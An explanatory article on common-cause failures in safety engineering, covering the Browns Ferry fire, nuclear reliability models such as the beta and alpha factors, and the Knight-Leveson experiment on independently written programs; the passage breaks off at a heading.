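# Common-cause failures: how one event defeats several safeguards at once, from nuclear plants to layered AI safety measures

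## What a common-cause failure is, and why backups depend on independence

A common-cause failure occurs when one shared cause makes two or more components fail during the period when the system needs them. It is a central problem in safety engineering because so much protection relies on backups. Nuclear engineers began to model these failures in the 1970s, and the same reasoning applies to chemical plants, computer networks and the safeguards that developers put around AI systems.

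A pressure vessel might have two sensors, either of which can trigger a shutdown. If each sensor misses a dangerous rise in pressure 1 time in 100, and the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same rise 1 time in 10,000. Rausand's *Common Cause Failures*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, uses such a pair to show how that calculation can go wrong. Both sensors may read the pressure through the same small pipe, which solids can plug, or a technician may have miscalibrated both. If the pipe is plugged, both sensors miss the rise even though neither is broken, and a third sensor on the same pipe would miss it too.

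### The basic terms

Redundancy means having more than one component that can do the same safety job, so that one can fail without harm. Diversity means making redundant components differ in design, maker, location or working principle, so that one cause is less likely to disable them all. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives the example of a plant that shuts down on either a pressure limit or a temperature limit. A plugged pressure pipe doesn't affect the temperature reading, so the plant can still shut down on the temperature limit.

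*Redundancy, Diversity, Segregation and Layout of Structures, Systems and Components* (2023), a guide for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), gives control rods and the injection of borated water as another diverse pair. Both stop a nuclear chain reaction, and the water can still be injected if a rod jams. Two products with different brand names can be less diverse than they seem, because they may contain parts from the same factory. ONR therefore expects plant operators to show, where reasonably practicable, that safety equipment and its parts do not come from the same sub-supplier.

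Defence in depth means placing several successive safeguards between a hazard and the harm it could do. ONR traces the idea to military planning and describes five levels for a nuclear plant:

1. Prevent abnormal operation.
2. Detect and control it if it happens.
3. Control the faults that the designers planned for.
4. Control severe conditions beyond those faults.
5. Limit the consequences of a radioactive release.

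Unlike redundant components, which do the same job side by side, these levels do different jobs in succession. ONR wants the levels to be as independent of one another as practicable, since a level that fails along with the one before it adds no protection.

Some safeguards are designed for a particular hazard, as a relief valve is for excess pressure. Generic safeguards, such as backup power, isolation and monitoring, are meant to work whatever the hazard is.

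Industries define common-cause failure slightly differently, mostly in how close together the failures must be. Rausand quotes a nuclear definition that requires components to be in a failed state at the same time or within a short interval, and a NASA definition that counts any failures during the same mission. The failures don't have to start at the same time. In Rausand's example, humidity in a production room slowly ruins several gas detectors, which may stop working at widely separated times. If nobody tests them in the meantime, none of them will be working when gas leaks.

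### Common causes and cascades

In a cascade, one failure causes the next. According to Rausand, this usually happens when a failed component's load shifts to its neighbours, which fail under the extra load and pass it on in turn. Suppose two pumps cool a tank together. If one seizes and the other burns out under the full flow, that is a cascade. If seaweed blocks the intake that feeds both, the failures have a common cause, and neither contributed to the other. *Study of common cause failures. Phase I*, an early classification of such events, put independent failures and cascade failures in separate classes.

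The distinction matters because the two failures need different remedies. A stronger second pump stops the cascade but doesn't solve the seaweed problem. That requires a second intake, which doesn't strengthen the weak pump.

### Root causes and coupling factors

A common-cause failure requires both a root cause and a coupling factor. The root cause is the basic event or flaw that makes a component fail. The coupling factor is a feature the components share that lets one root cause affect them all. Rausand uses the root cause to explain why an item failed and the coupling factor to explain why several did. For the two pressure sensors, the solids are the root cause and the shared pipe is the coupling factor. Either filtering the fluid or giving each sensor its own pipe would prevent the double failure.

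Designers often have more control over the coupling. Metal corrodes and people make mistakes, and no design removes every such cause, but a designer can decide whether two generators stand in the same basement. Looking for coupling factors amounts, as Rausand puts it, to looking for similarities. The usual ones are these:

| Coupling factor | A root cause it could spread | What fails together |
|---|---|---|
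| Location | Fire, flood or corrosive vapour | Everything in the room |
| Design | A part weaker than its designers believed | All components of that model |
| Software | A hidden programming error | Every controller running the program |
| Supplies | Loss of electricity, cooling water or compressed air | Everything on that supply |
| Maintenance | A wrong setting, repeated by one crew | Everything the crew serviced |
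| Shared assumptions | An estimate of the worst flood that is too low | All safeguards built to that estimate |

Shared assumptions are the hardest of these to find by inspection. Two safeguards can have different makers, be in different buildings and work on different principles, yet both depend on the same wrong figure in a specification.

In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) describe a software failure as a hidden defect triggered by an operating condition. Redundant controllers with the same program all contain the defect, but they fail together only if the trigger reaches them at the same time. If maintenance staff have switched off half the controllers, the trigger affects only the other half.

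Components can also share some coupling factors but not others. Shorthill and colleagues consider three components governed by the same procedures, with only two of them in the same location. A faulty procedure threatens all three, while a fire at the shared location threatens only the two there. Whether the components are independent therefore depends on the cause of failure.

A similarity between safeguards is only a reason to investigate, because it may not link their failures in any important way. Analysts at Idaho National Laboratory and the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, have warned that uncertainty in this kind of modelling can also lead to overestimates of common-cause failure.

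### Why more layers stop helping

Components are independent when the failure of one does not change the probability that another fails. The probability that all of them fail is then the product of their separate probabilities. For example, three independent layers that each fail 1 time in 10 all fail together 1 time in 1,000.

Now suppose that a single cause, with a probability of 1 in 100, defeats all three layers at once. Each layer still fails 1 time in 10 overall, so anyone who tested the layers one at a time would see no difference. Write *q* for the probability that a layer fails for reasons of its own when the shared cause is absent. Then:

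0.01 + 0.99 × *q* = 0.1, which gives *q* = 1/11, or about 0.091.

All three layers fail if the shared cause occurs, or if it does not occur and each layer happens to fail separately:

0.01 + 0.99 × (1/11)³ ≈ 0.0107.

Joint failure now has a probability of about 1.1 percent, nearly eleven times the figure from the product rule. The gap widens as layers are added:

| Layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, with the shared cause | Chance that the last layer fails once the others have |
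|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | – |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 18% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 59% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.007% | 94% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0006% | 99% |

The right-hand column shows why. A layer matters only when the others have failed, and as layers are added, the shared cause is more often responsible for those failures. The fifth layer normally works nine times in ten, but only about one time in 160 when the other four have failed.

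For any number of layers, with *c* as the probability of the shared cause, the rule is:

P(all fail) = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

However close to zero the second term gets, the total never falls below *c*. Adding more layers of the same kind does not lower this minimum, and neither does making each layer better at resisting its own separate faults. Making the shared cause rarer does lower it, and so does adding a layer that the cause cannot reach. A fourth layer of that sort, itself failing 1 time in 10, would cut joint failure from 1.07 percent to about 0.11 percent, while a fourth layer exposed to the cause would cut it only to 1.007 percent. In the example, a tenth of each layer's failures come from the shared cause, a fraction that engineers call the beta factor.

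Regulators build a version of this floor into their rules. ONR limits the reliability an operator may claim for any single system, however much redundancy it contains. The cut-off is typically between 1 failure in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. By the product rule, four identical pumps that each fail 1 time in 100 would all fail together 1 time in 100 million. An operator who put that number in a safety case, the structured argument that a plant is safe enough, would have to defend a claim a thousand times stronger than even a cut-off of 1 in 100,000 permits. If a safety job needs more reliability than the cut-off allows, ONR expects operators to consider diverse systems.

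Extra layers can also do harm. ONR points out that each additional pressure-relief valve is one more valve that may open when it should not.

### Two layers with correlated failures

In the simplest case, a single cause always defeats every layer. More often, two layers only tend to fail on the same occasions, and a correlation can describe how strong that tendency is.

Let *X*₁ equal 1 when the first layer fails and 0 when it works, and define *X*₂ in the same way for the second. If the layers fail with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, those are also the averages of *X*₁ and *X*₂, and the variances are *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) and *p*₂(1 − *p*₂). The product *X*₁*X*₂ equals 1 only when both layers fail, so its average is the probability of joint failure. The covariance is that average minus *p*₁*p*₂. The correlation *r* is the covariance divided by the square root of the two variances multiplied together.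 Solving for joint failure gives:

P(both fail) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

When *r* is zero, only the product rule remains, so two layers that fail 10 percent and 5 percent of the time fail together 0.5 percent of the time. For these layers, the square root is 0.0654, so a correlation of 0.3 adds 1.96 percentage points and raises joint failure to about 2.5 percent, five times the independent figure. With that correlation, when the better layer has failed, the other fails about half the time instead of one time in ten.

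The probability of joint failure cannot exceed 5 percent, because the two layers cannot fail together more often than the better one fails. This also limits their correlation, *r*, to about 0.69. A correlation of 1 is possible only when both layers have the same failure probability. Identical copies of a program that receive identical inputs come close to that case. The probability of joint failure then equals the failure probability of one copy, and the second copy gives no protection against errors in the program.

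Failures can also be negatively correlated. Rausand mentions two machines that heat or shake each other. When one is down for repair, the other runs in better conditions and is less likely to fail. Positive dependence is usually the relevant kind in risk analysis.

The formula covers two layers and does not by itself extend to three. In the earlier example of three layers with a shared cause, the correlation between any two is only 0.09, yet the probability that all three fail rises nearly elevenfold. With the same pairwise figures, that probability could be anywhere from zero to 1.8 percent. Anyone who relies on three or more layers needs to know how they fail as a group, which testing them in pairs does not show.

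### Why generic safeguards are the most exposed

The designer of a relief valve knows that it must protect against high pressure, and can check whether high pressure might jam it. Plants install backup power because nobody can foresee every way of losing the main supply, so its designer can't check every cause in the same way. Some of the unforeseen causes may also disable the backup. The floor *c* is the combined probability of every cause that would defeat all the layers together. For a generic safeguard such as backup power, the analysis leaves out some of those causes because nobody foresaw them.

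Routine testing is of limited help in finding common causes of failure. Starting in 99 of 100 monthly tests shows that a generator works on ordinary days, but the plant will need it when something has already gone wrong. The same event may have damaged the generator, as when the 2011 tsunami flooded generators at Fukushima Daiichi. Tests can also miss rare causes that they could in principle reveal. A cause that strikes on average once in 1,000 trials has about a 90 percent chance of not appearing in the first 100.

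ONR's consultation draft of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) asks designers to ensure that essential services, such as emergency electricity and cooling water, are not made less reliable by the faults they must respond to. An engineer can check this for each fault on a list. For dependencies that nobody has identified, ONR's 2023 guide recommends alternative and independent equipment, so that the plant does not rely too heavily on one system.

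That advice is sensible, but nobody can show that two systems are independent with respect to a cause nobody has thought of. Engineers can make it less likely that an unforeseen cause will reach both systems by removing the similarities they can see, but they have to estimate the remaining probability by judgement. Multiplying the systems' separate failure rates to get the chance that both fail treats that probability as zero.

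## Counting failures that happen together: nuclear power, 1970s to 2026

Early reliability estimates for nuclear plants mostly left out common-cause failures. Engineers divide a reactor's emergency systems into trains, each a set of pumps, valves and controls that can do the whole job alone. To find the chance of losing every train, analysts estimated each train's chance of failing and multiplied those chances together, as the NRC's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1988) explains. The NRC wrote this guide, usually called NUREG/CR-4780, with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for American power companies.

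If failures were independent, engineers would also get plenty of warning before an accident. An outside committee led by the physicist Harold Lewis made this point in a review for the NRC, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978). The committee imagined an accident that needs three independent events, each with a probability of 1 in 100. The accident has a probability of 1 in a million, but each event happens often enough to study. On those figures, the first two events would coincide about a hundred times for every accident, and engineers could learn from each occasion. If the events share a cause, all three may happen together before engineers have seen any two coincide.

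### The Browns Ferry fire

On 22 March 1975, Units 1 and 2 of the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama were running at full power. Cables ran to equipment for both reactors from a cable spreading room below their shared control room. Workers there were resealing a gap in the wall that they had opened to add cables, and they checked for leaks by watching whether moving air disturbed a candle flame. According to the NRC's *Cable Fire at Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant* (1975), the plant kept the air pressure slightly higher on the workers' side of the wall, so air flowed through any gap towards the reactor building. The candle lit the temporary polyurethane seal, and the fire spread along the cables and through the wall. It burned for seven and a half hours and destroyed more than 1,600 cables, by the count in *Safety Deficiencies at Browns Ferry Nuclear*, a paper from the anti-nuclear campaign group NIRS.

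The NRC's *Cable Tray Fire Causes Extensive Damage at Browns Ferry* gives the sequence at Unit 1. The fire started at about 12:20, and about twenty minutes later the controls and instruments of the emergency cooling systems began to behave oddly. Operators shut the reactor down at 12:51. Three minutes later they lost the electrical boards that powered cooling systems. The reactor still needed water, because radioactive decay in the fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown. At about 13:00 the valves on the main steam lines closed automatically, cutting off steam to the condenser and to the steam-driven main feedwater pumps.

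The operators improvised by opening relief valves at 13:20 to lower the pressure until the condensate booster pumps, which were not part of the emergency cooling systems, could push water into the reactor. At about 18:00 the relief valves closed, the pressure rose again, and only the control rod drive pumps could still deliver water. Lewis and colleagues point out that such a pump was not designed for this job and that its capacity was too small for the long term. The operators regained control of the valves at 21:50 and established normal shutdown cooling the next morning. The water had fallen from its normal level of about 5 metres above the fuel, but it stayed at least 1.2 metres above it.

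Browns Ferry had redundant safety equipment in two divisions, and the fire damaged the control cables of both. Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, counts all of Unit 1's emergency core cooling systems as disabled, along with most of Unit 2's. The pumps' coupling factor was the route of their cables, since the pumps had not burned. The plant had requirements for keeping redundant cables apart so that a fire in one cable tray could not disable both sets, but Lewis and colleagues found that the plant as built had violated them.

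People have disagreed ever since about how close the plant came to a meltdown. The NRC's account reproduces a 1976 article from the journal *Nuclear Safety*, which argued that Unit 1 had enough cooling water throughout and other options in reserve, such as using Unit 2's pumps or reconnecting another cooling system with a short piece of pipe stored nearby. These were real defences, but much less certain than the automatic systems the fire had disabled, because several of them needed people to open valves by hand or restore power during the fire.

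The Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC published later that year, put the chance of a meltdown, given the fire, at about 1 in 300. Lewis's committee would not say whether that was right because it distrusted the study's method. Seven of Unit 1's eleven relief valves failed early in the fire, and the other four failed after five and a half hours. Those four ran on compressed air from one shared tank, which frequent use had emptied. The study instead treated the time of their failure as random, with an average of five and a half hours, and calculated a 63 percent chance that they would have failed sooner. The committee noted that the same formula would give a car that had just gone 250 miles on a full tank a 15 percent chance of going 500 miles on the next.

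An NRC review group published its recommendations the following February. Collins, Levine and colleagues (1976), in *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire*, noted that much of what now looked evident had not been so when the regulator licensed the plant. New fire rules followed. The best known, Appendix R of 1980, requires operators to keep at least one train of the equipment for a safe shutdown free of fire damage. Where redundant trains share a fire area, the operator generally has three choices:

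- put a barrier between them that can withstand fire for three hours;
- leave more than 20 feet (6 metres) between them, with nothing combustible in the gap, and install fire detectors and automatic suppression;
- enclose one train in a one-hour barrier, again with detectors and automatic suppression.

All three assume that a fire will start and try to keep it from reaching both trains.

### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

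The Reactor Safety Study, also called WASH-1400, appeared in October 1975, seven months after the fire. Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, directed the three-year project with Saul Levine of the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor. Earlier estimates of accident probabilities had been wildly inconsistent, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Rasmussen's team instead built its estimate from parts. It used event trees to trace what might happen after an initial fault, depending on which safety systems worked, and fault trees to trace the component failures that could make each system fail.

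The study considered dependence, and in selected cases it used what analysts call the square-root method, which starts from two extremes. If two trains each fail 1 time in 100 and are independent, both fail with a probability of 0.0001. If one always fails when the other does, the probability is 0.01. The method multiplies these two figures and takes the square root, which gives 0.001. This is a reasonable guess for someone who knows nothing about how the trains fail together, but it uses no records of joint failures.

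Lewis and colleagues praised the event trees and fault trees as a sound method but called the treatment of common-cause failure inadequate. The study had looked for shared causes only in event trees that it had selected for other reasons. It could therefore miss an accident sequence that seemed negligible if the failures were independent but became likely if a fire or flood caused several of them together. The study did not identify fire as an important way for an accident to begin. The committee couldn't tell whether the study's estimate of the overall probability of a meltdown was too high or too low, since the study had also given operators too little credit for improvisation like that which saved Browns Ferry. The committee was certain that the study had understated its margins of error, partly because nobody could quantify common-cause failures.

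*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which set the committee's findings beside EPRI's own earlier reviews, defended the study. It argued that the study's results were too optimistic by less than a factor of 4, if at all, and were more probably pessimistic. Even if that is right for the totals, pessimism in one part of the calculation may be hiding optimism about shared causes in another.

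The committee itself proposed dealing with the initiating events directly. It listed eight kinds, including fires, earthquakes, massive electrical failure, human error, and floods and tsunamis, and thought that most of them were already known. If a plant had an adequate defence against each, much of the argument about modelling common-cause failures would become irrelevant. Analysts still needed to quantify the other causes that could make two pumps fail together, such as a bad batch of bearings or a repeated maintenance mistake.

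### The beta factor

Karl Fleming's beta-factor model supplied one. A 1976 risk study of a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor applied it to all redundant active components, with values taken from operating experience at other reactors. The calculation for two trains goes as follows:

1. Take the total probability that one train fails when needed, *Q*. Suppose it is 0.01.
2. Estimate beta, the fraction of a train's failures that come from shared causes. Suppose it is 0.05.
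3. Split *Q* into a shared part, β*Q* = 0.0005, and a separate part, (1 − β)*Q* = 0.0095.
4. Assume that the shared part always disables both trains, and that the separate parts are independent.
5. Add the two ways of losing both trains: β*Q* + [(1 − β)*Q*]² = 0.0005 + 0.00009 = 0.00059.

The answer is almost six times the 0.0001 that multiplication gives. Of the total, 85 percent comes from the shared part, although only one failure in twenty has a shared cause. Further trains change it very little:

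| Trains, any one of which is enough | Independent | Square-root method | Beta factor of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.00059 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.00050 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.00001 | 0.00050 |

With two trains, the square-root method gives a higher probability of system failure than the beta factor does. Applied in the same way to three trains, it gives a probability only one-fifth as high as the beta factor's, because it still assumes that each added train makes system failure ten times less likely.

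The model became popular partly because it needs so little data. According to the second volume of the NRC's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*, from 1989, an analyst can estimate beta from failures alone, without knowing how many times the equipment worked. Plants did not generally record those successes. Beta also seemed to be similar for very different kinds of component, so analysts could use a value from one kind for another.

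That convenience can mislead, because a plant that improves its pumps can't assume its old beta still applies. Suppose better maintenance halves the separate failures in the example but not the shared ones. Each train now fails with a probability of 0.00525 instead of 0.01, and the true chance of losing both is about 0.00052, barely lower than before. An analyst who enters the new total but keeps beta at 0.05 will underestimate that chance at 0.00029. Beta has risen to about 0.095, because shared causes now make up a larger share of fewer failures.

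The parameter also covers only some shared causes. If two pumps take electricity from one switchboard, a good analyst puts the switchboard in the fault tree as a component that can fail. NUREG/CR-4780 reserves beta and similar factors for the shared causes that the tree does not show, and warns against counting the same event in both the tree and the factor.

### Multiple Greek letters and alpha factors

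The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause disables every train, but plant records show that it often disables only some. The NRC's 1989 volume describes the model as reasonably accurate, and slightly pessimistic, for groups of up to three or four. For larger groups, the model generally exaggerated the danger.

The multiple Greek letter model adds a parameter for each further train. Beta becomes the probability that the cause of one component's failure also disables at least one other. Gamma is the probability that a cause which has disabled two disables at least one more, and delta continues the series to a fourth. For three components, the probabilities are:

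- one particular component fails alone: *Q*₁ = (1 − β)*Q*
- one particular pair fails together: *Q*₂ = ½β(1 − γ)*Q*
- all three fail together: *Q*₃ = βγ*Q*

The factor of one half appears because each component has two possible partners in a double failure. With *Q* still at 0.01 and beta at 0.05, suppose gamma is 0.5, so half the shared causes that reach a second train also reach the third. If any one train is enough, the system fails only when all three do, and the chance of that falls to about 0.00025, half the beta-factor figure.

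The correction can also raise the estimate. If the plant needs two of the three trains, the system fails as soon as any two do. The beta-factor model then gives 0.00077 and the Greek letter model gives 0.00090, because there are three possible pairs and the beta-factor model ignores shared causes that disable only two trains. Whether the beta-factor model is pessimistic therefore depends on how many trains the plant needs.

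Mosleh and Siu proposed the alpha-factor model in 1987, as O'Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, recount. It describes the same kinds of partial failure but starts from a different count. Beta and gamma are fractions of component failures, whereas an alpha factor is a fraction of failure events. In a group of *m* components, let *n*ₖ be the number of recorded events in which exactly *k* of them failed. Then:

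αₖ = *n*ₖ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *n*ₘ)

Suppose groups of three pumps have had 100 failure events. In 95 of them one pump failed, in 3 two failed, and in 2 all three failed. The alpha factors are 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. Those events involved 107 pump failures, 12 of them shared, so beta is 12/107, or about 0.11. Only 5 percent of the events had a shared cause, so anyone who reads an alpha factor as a beta factor will underestimate the dependence.

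The main gain is statistical, because failures are recorded as events and analysts can therefore estimate alpha factors directly and quantify their uncertainty, which NUREG/CR-4780 describes as fairly difficult to do rigorously for the Greek letters. To turn alpha factors into probabilities, analysts also need to know how the plant tests its equipment. Degonish (2026), in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*, notes that NUREG/CR-5485, the NRC's 1998 modelling guide, separates plants that test redundant components together from plants that test them in turn. For two pumps, testing in turn roughly halves the estimated probability of a joint failure, because the same number of recorded events comes from about twice as many opportunities to find one.

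All three models remain in use. The NRC's handbook for its own analysts, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), covers each of them. In Britain, analysts still normally used the beta factor for the advanced gas-cooled reactors when Rowlands and El-Shanawany (2014), in *UK Experience of Developing Alpha Factors for Use in Nuclear PRA Models*, considered replacing it.

### What US plants have recorded

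Idaho National Laboratory keeps the NRC's database of common-cause events. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the current estimates, which draw on events from 2006 to 2020. For two motor-driven pumps that fail to start, the generic alpha factor is 0.0107, meaning that both pumps fail in about 1 failure event in 93. If each pump fails 1 time in 100 and the plant tests them together, the chance that neither starts is about 0.0003, three times what it would be if they failed independently. This correction is smaller than the one in the worked example.

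The average conceals large differences between causes. Ma and colleagues also report separate alpha factors for the same pumps:

| Cause of the failure | Alpha factor for both pumps | Roughly one event in |
|---|---|---|
| All causes | 0.0107 | 93 |
| Design, manufacture or installation | 0.0152 | 66 |
| Human error or poor procedures | 0.0194 | 52 |
| Environment, such as heat, fire or debris | 0.0347 | 29 |

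Each of the five cause groups has its own total of failures, and three of the groups are above the average. The remaining two, faults inside the component and "other", lower the average. A worn part usually affects one pump, while hot air or a wrong instruction can easily affect both.

The NRC developed these separate factors for judging incidents after the fact. When inspectors find a pump disabled by a maintenance error, for example, the NRC has to estimate how likely the second pump was to have the same problem. Plant operators objected to using an average that included causes that clearly weren't involved.

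The kind of equipment also matters, although analysts in 1989 had the impression that it didn't. Before adding a component's data, analysts choose a prior, a starting estimate based on wider experience. Ma and colleagues found that priors for pumps and generators were 40 to 70 percent below the generic one, while those for strainers, which filter debris out of cooling water, were two to three times higher. They prefer these component-specific estimates to the cause-specific ones, which they consider more uncertain.

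Meanwhile, the events themselves have become rare:

| Period | Common-cause events | Events per year | Events in which the whole group failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | 164 | 32.8 | 25 |
| 2002–2006 | 106 | 21.2 | 23 |
| 2007–2011 | 78 | 15.6 | 14 |
| 2012–2016 | 44 | 8.8 | 5 |
| 2017–2020 | 13 | 3.3 | 2 |

The last period is a year shorter than the others, but the annual rate still fell by nine-tenths. Better equipment and maintenance could have caused the fall, but so could changes in what plants report, and the counts alone don't show which.

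### How far to trust the estimates

Failure rates are harder to estimate when there are fewer failures. Two complete failures in four years are compatible, at the usual 95 percent level, with a true rate anywhere from about 0.06 to 1.8 a year, a thirtyfold range. For the 25 in 1997–2001, the range is little more than twofold. The database uses a moving fifteen-year window, so each update drops older years with more failures and adds recent years with fewer. Ma and colleagues expect estimation to become increasingly difficult and think it may need a new method.

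Dividing the data by cause makes the shortage worse. Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026), in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, examined the cause-specific estimates for EPRI and the reactor company Westinghouse. An estimate's error factor measures how far the upper end of its plausible range lies above its middle. About a quarter of the entries had an error factor above 20, and 5 percent had one above 10,000. An estimate that uncertain gives almost no information about the equipment. The reviewers would replace every entry above 20 with expert judgement.

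Someone also has to judge what caused each event and whether it counts as a failure. Wishart and colleagues repeat an example from the NRC's coding guide, in which a pump fails in a humid room. A steam leak made the room humid, but the moisture got in because maintenance staff had not sealed the pump's control cabinet. The database allows only one cause per event, and either environment or human error would be defensible. In several cases, the reviewers found that the record of a joint failure listed one cause while the records of the individual failures listed another. About a third of the joint events from 2006 to 2020 involved instruments that had drifted outside their permitted settings, and those events may not have been functional failures.

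Over two years from 1984, ten teams from eight countries analysed the same emergency feedwater system at the Grohnde plant in Germany, using the same data on independent failures. NUREG/CR-4780 reports that most of the variation the analysts introduced came from the early, qualitative stage, when they decided which failures could be linked. Once they agreed on that and interpreted the data in the same way, the choice among the established models made little difference. More elaborate formulas are therefore unlikely to improve the estimates much unless the records also improve.

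Rare external events fit the method worst. In events that the database attributes to extreme environmental stress, such as debris blocking a water intake, the alpha factor for a pair of components is 0.219, about ten times the all-cause average. Wishart and colleagues argue that these events should be left out of the count because the standard models treat joint failures as random and equally possible after any initial fault, whereas debris in the intake both starts the emergency and disables the pumps that should respond to it. They recommend modelling each hazard separately, by estimating how often it occurs and which equipment it would disable. Lewis and colleagues proposed a similar approach in 1978, and it also applies to a tsunami like the one that struck Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. Removing these events also lowers the alpha factors for everything else, so it makes a risk estimate more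 accurate only if the analyst includes the hazard elsewhere.

Another gap in the records is that the NRC's database collects events one reactor at a time, although a single event can affect several. The Browns Ferry fire, for example, damaged the safety systems of two reactors. Some risk models nevertheless apply the database's factors to equipment at neighbouring reactors. Ma and colleagues report a concern that this exaggerates the risk, because the links between reactors are probably weaker than those within one in most cases. Idaho National Laboratory plans to search for events across whole sites, starting with emergency generators and the pumps and strainers that supply cooling water.

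Practitioners can answer that a rough factor is still far better than none. If the two trains each fail 1 time in 100 and the true beta is 0.05, the chance of losing both is 0.00059. An analyst who guesses half or double the true beta will estimate that chance at 0.00035 or 0.0011, which is wrong by a factor of less than two. Assuming the trains fail independently gives 0.0001, which is wrong by a factor of six. The advantage of using a rough beta grows as equipment improves. If each train fails only 1 time in 1,000, the same beta makes joint failure about fifty times more likely than it would be if the failures were independent.

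This is a strong argument for using some factor in every calculation with redundant equipment, even if the factor comes largely from expert judgement. But it depends on the estimate being within a few-fold of the true value. Decades of data on pump failures make that plausible for pumps. Analysts have much less evidence for a flood higher than any on record, or for a fault in software that every train runs.

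## Independently written programs that fail on the same inputs, 1978 to 2026

A second copy of a program gives no protection against its authors' mistakes. As Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) pointed out, copying software also copies its faults.

N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis set out in a 1978 paper, replaces identical copies of a program with versions written by different teams. The teams work from the same specification without consulting one another, and all the finished versions run on every input. A voter compares their outputs and passes on the majority's answer, so if one team has made a mistake, the other versions outvote it.

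How much this helps depends on whether the versions fail independently. Suppose three versions each fail on 1 input in 1,000. The vote can go wrong only when at least two fail on the same input. If the failures are independent, that happens on about 3 inputs in a million. With five versions, the vote can go wrong on about 1 input in 100 million.

Independence would also make high reliability much easier to demonstrate. To be 99 percent confident that a program fails on no more than 1 demand in 1,000, testers must run it through about 4,600 demands without a failure, as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity*. Demonstrating 1 in a million would take 4.6 million demands. But if a plant is safe as long as either of two versions works, and the two fail independently, testers could demonstrate 1 in 1,000 for each and multiply the two figures to get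 1 in a million.

### The Knight-Leveson experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported the first experiment designed to test the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. The Airbus A310 already used two different programs for its wing flaps and slats, and Swedish State Railways used two for signalling around Gothenburg, where the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. Some advocates thought each version could be less reliable than a program used alone, and one had suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists.

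Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote their own version of the same program, part of a simple anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 points from a simulated radar and checks fifteen geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size. It uses the results to decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students had fifteen worked examples for debugging and could consult textbooks but not one another.

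Each version then had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each version, because a common set might have filtered out the faults that the versions shared. Finally, they ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs and compared each version's 241 results per input with those of another, heavily tested program, counting any discrepancy as a failure.

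The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on slightly under 1 percent of the inputs. The average was about 700 failures in a million. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two versions failed together:

| Versions that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Some coincidences would occur even among independent versions, so Knight and Leveson calculated how many to expect. If version *i* fails with probability *p*ᵢ, the chances that no version fails on an input, that exactly one does, and that more than one does are:

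- *P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₂₇)
- *P*₁ = *P*₀ × [*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂/(1 − *p*₂) + … + *p*₂₇/(1 − *p*₂₇)]
- *P*(more than one) = 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁

If the versions failed independently, the measured failure rates would lead two or more to fail together on about 127 inputs in a million, with a standard deviation of about 11, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?*, a 2026 blog post that reworks the figures. The observed count was 100 standard deviations higher, and Knight and Leveson needed only 2.33 to reject independence at the 99 percent level. The gap is even wider for three or more versions failing together, where independence implies less than one input and 704 were observed.

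### What the programmers got wrong

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the 27 programs, and about half of them involved two or more programs. One condition the programs had to test was whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is zero if that point is at the end of the line and 180 degrees if it is in the middle. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. The mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

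Programs that contain the same mistake do not always fail on the same inputs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but these programs compared numbers to limited precision, so some borderline cases came out differently. The mistake caused each of the four versions to fail between 71 and 206 times, but it caused more than one version to fail on only eight inputs.

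Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, found apparently different errors that made independently written versions of a program fail on the same inputs, because certain special cases cause difficulty in several parts of the problem. So a project can't conclude that its versions will fail separately, even if it compares their source code and finds no mistake in common.

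Every shared fault in the first analysis appeared in programs from both universities, and even the version by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of the problem were harder than others, or that testing removes one-off slips more easily than common misconceptions. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to debug.

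### The critics and the reply

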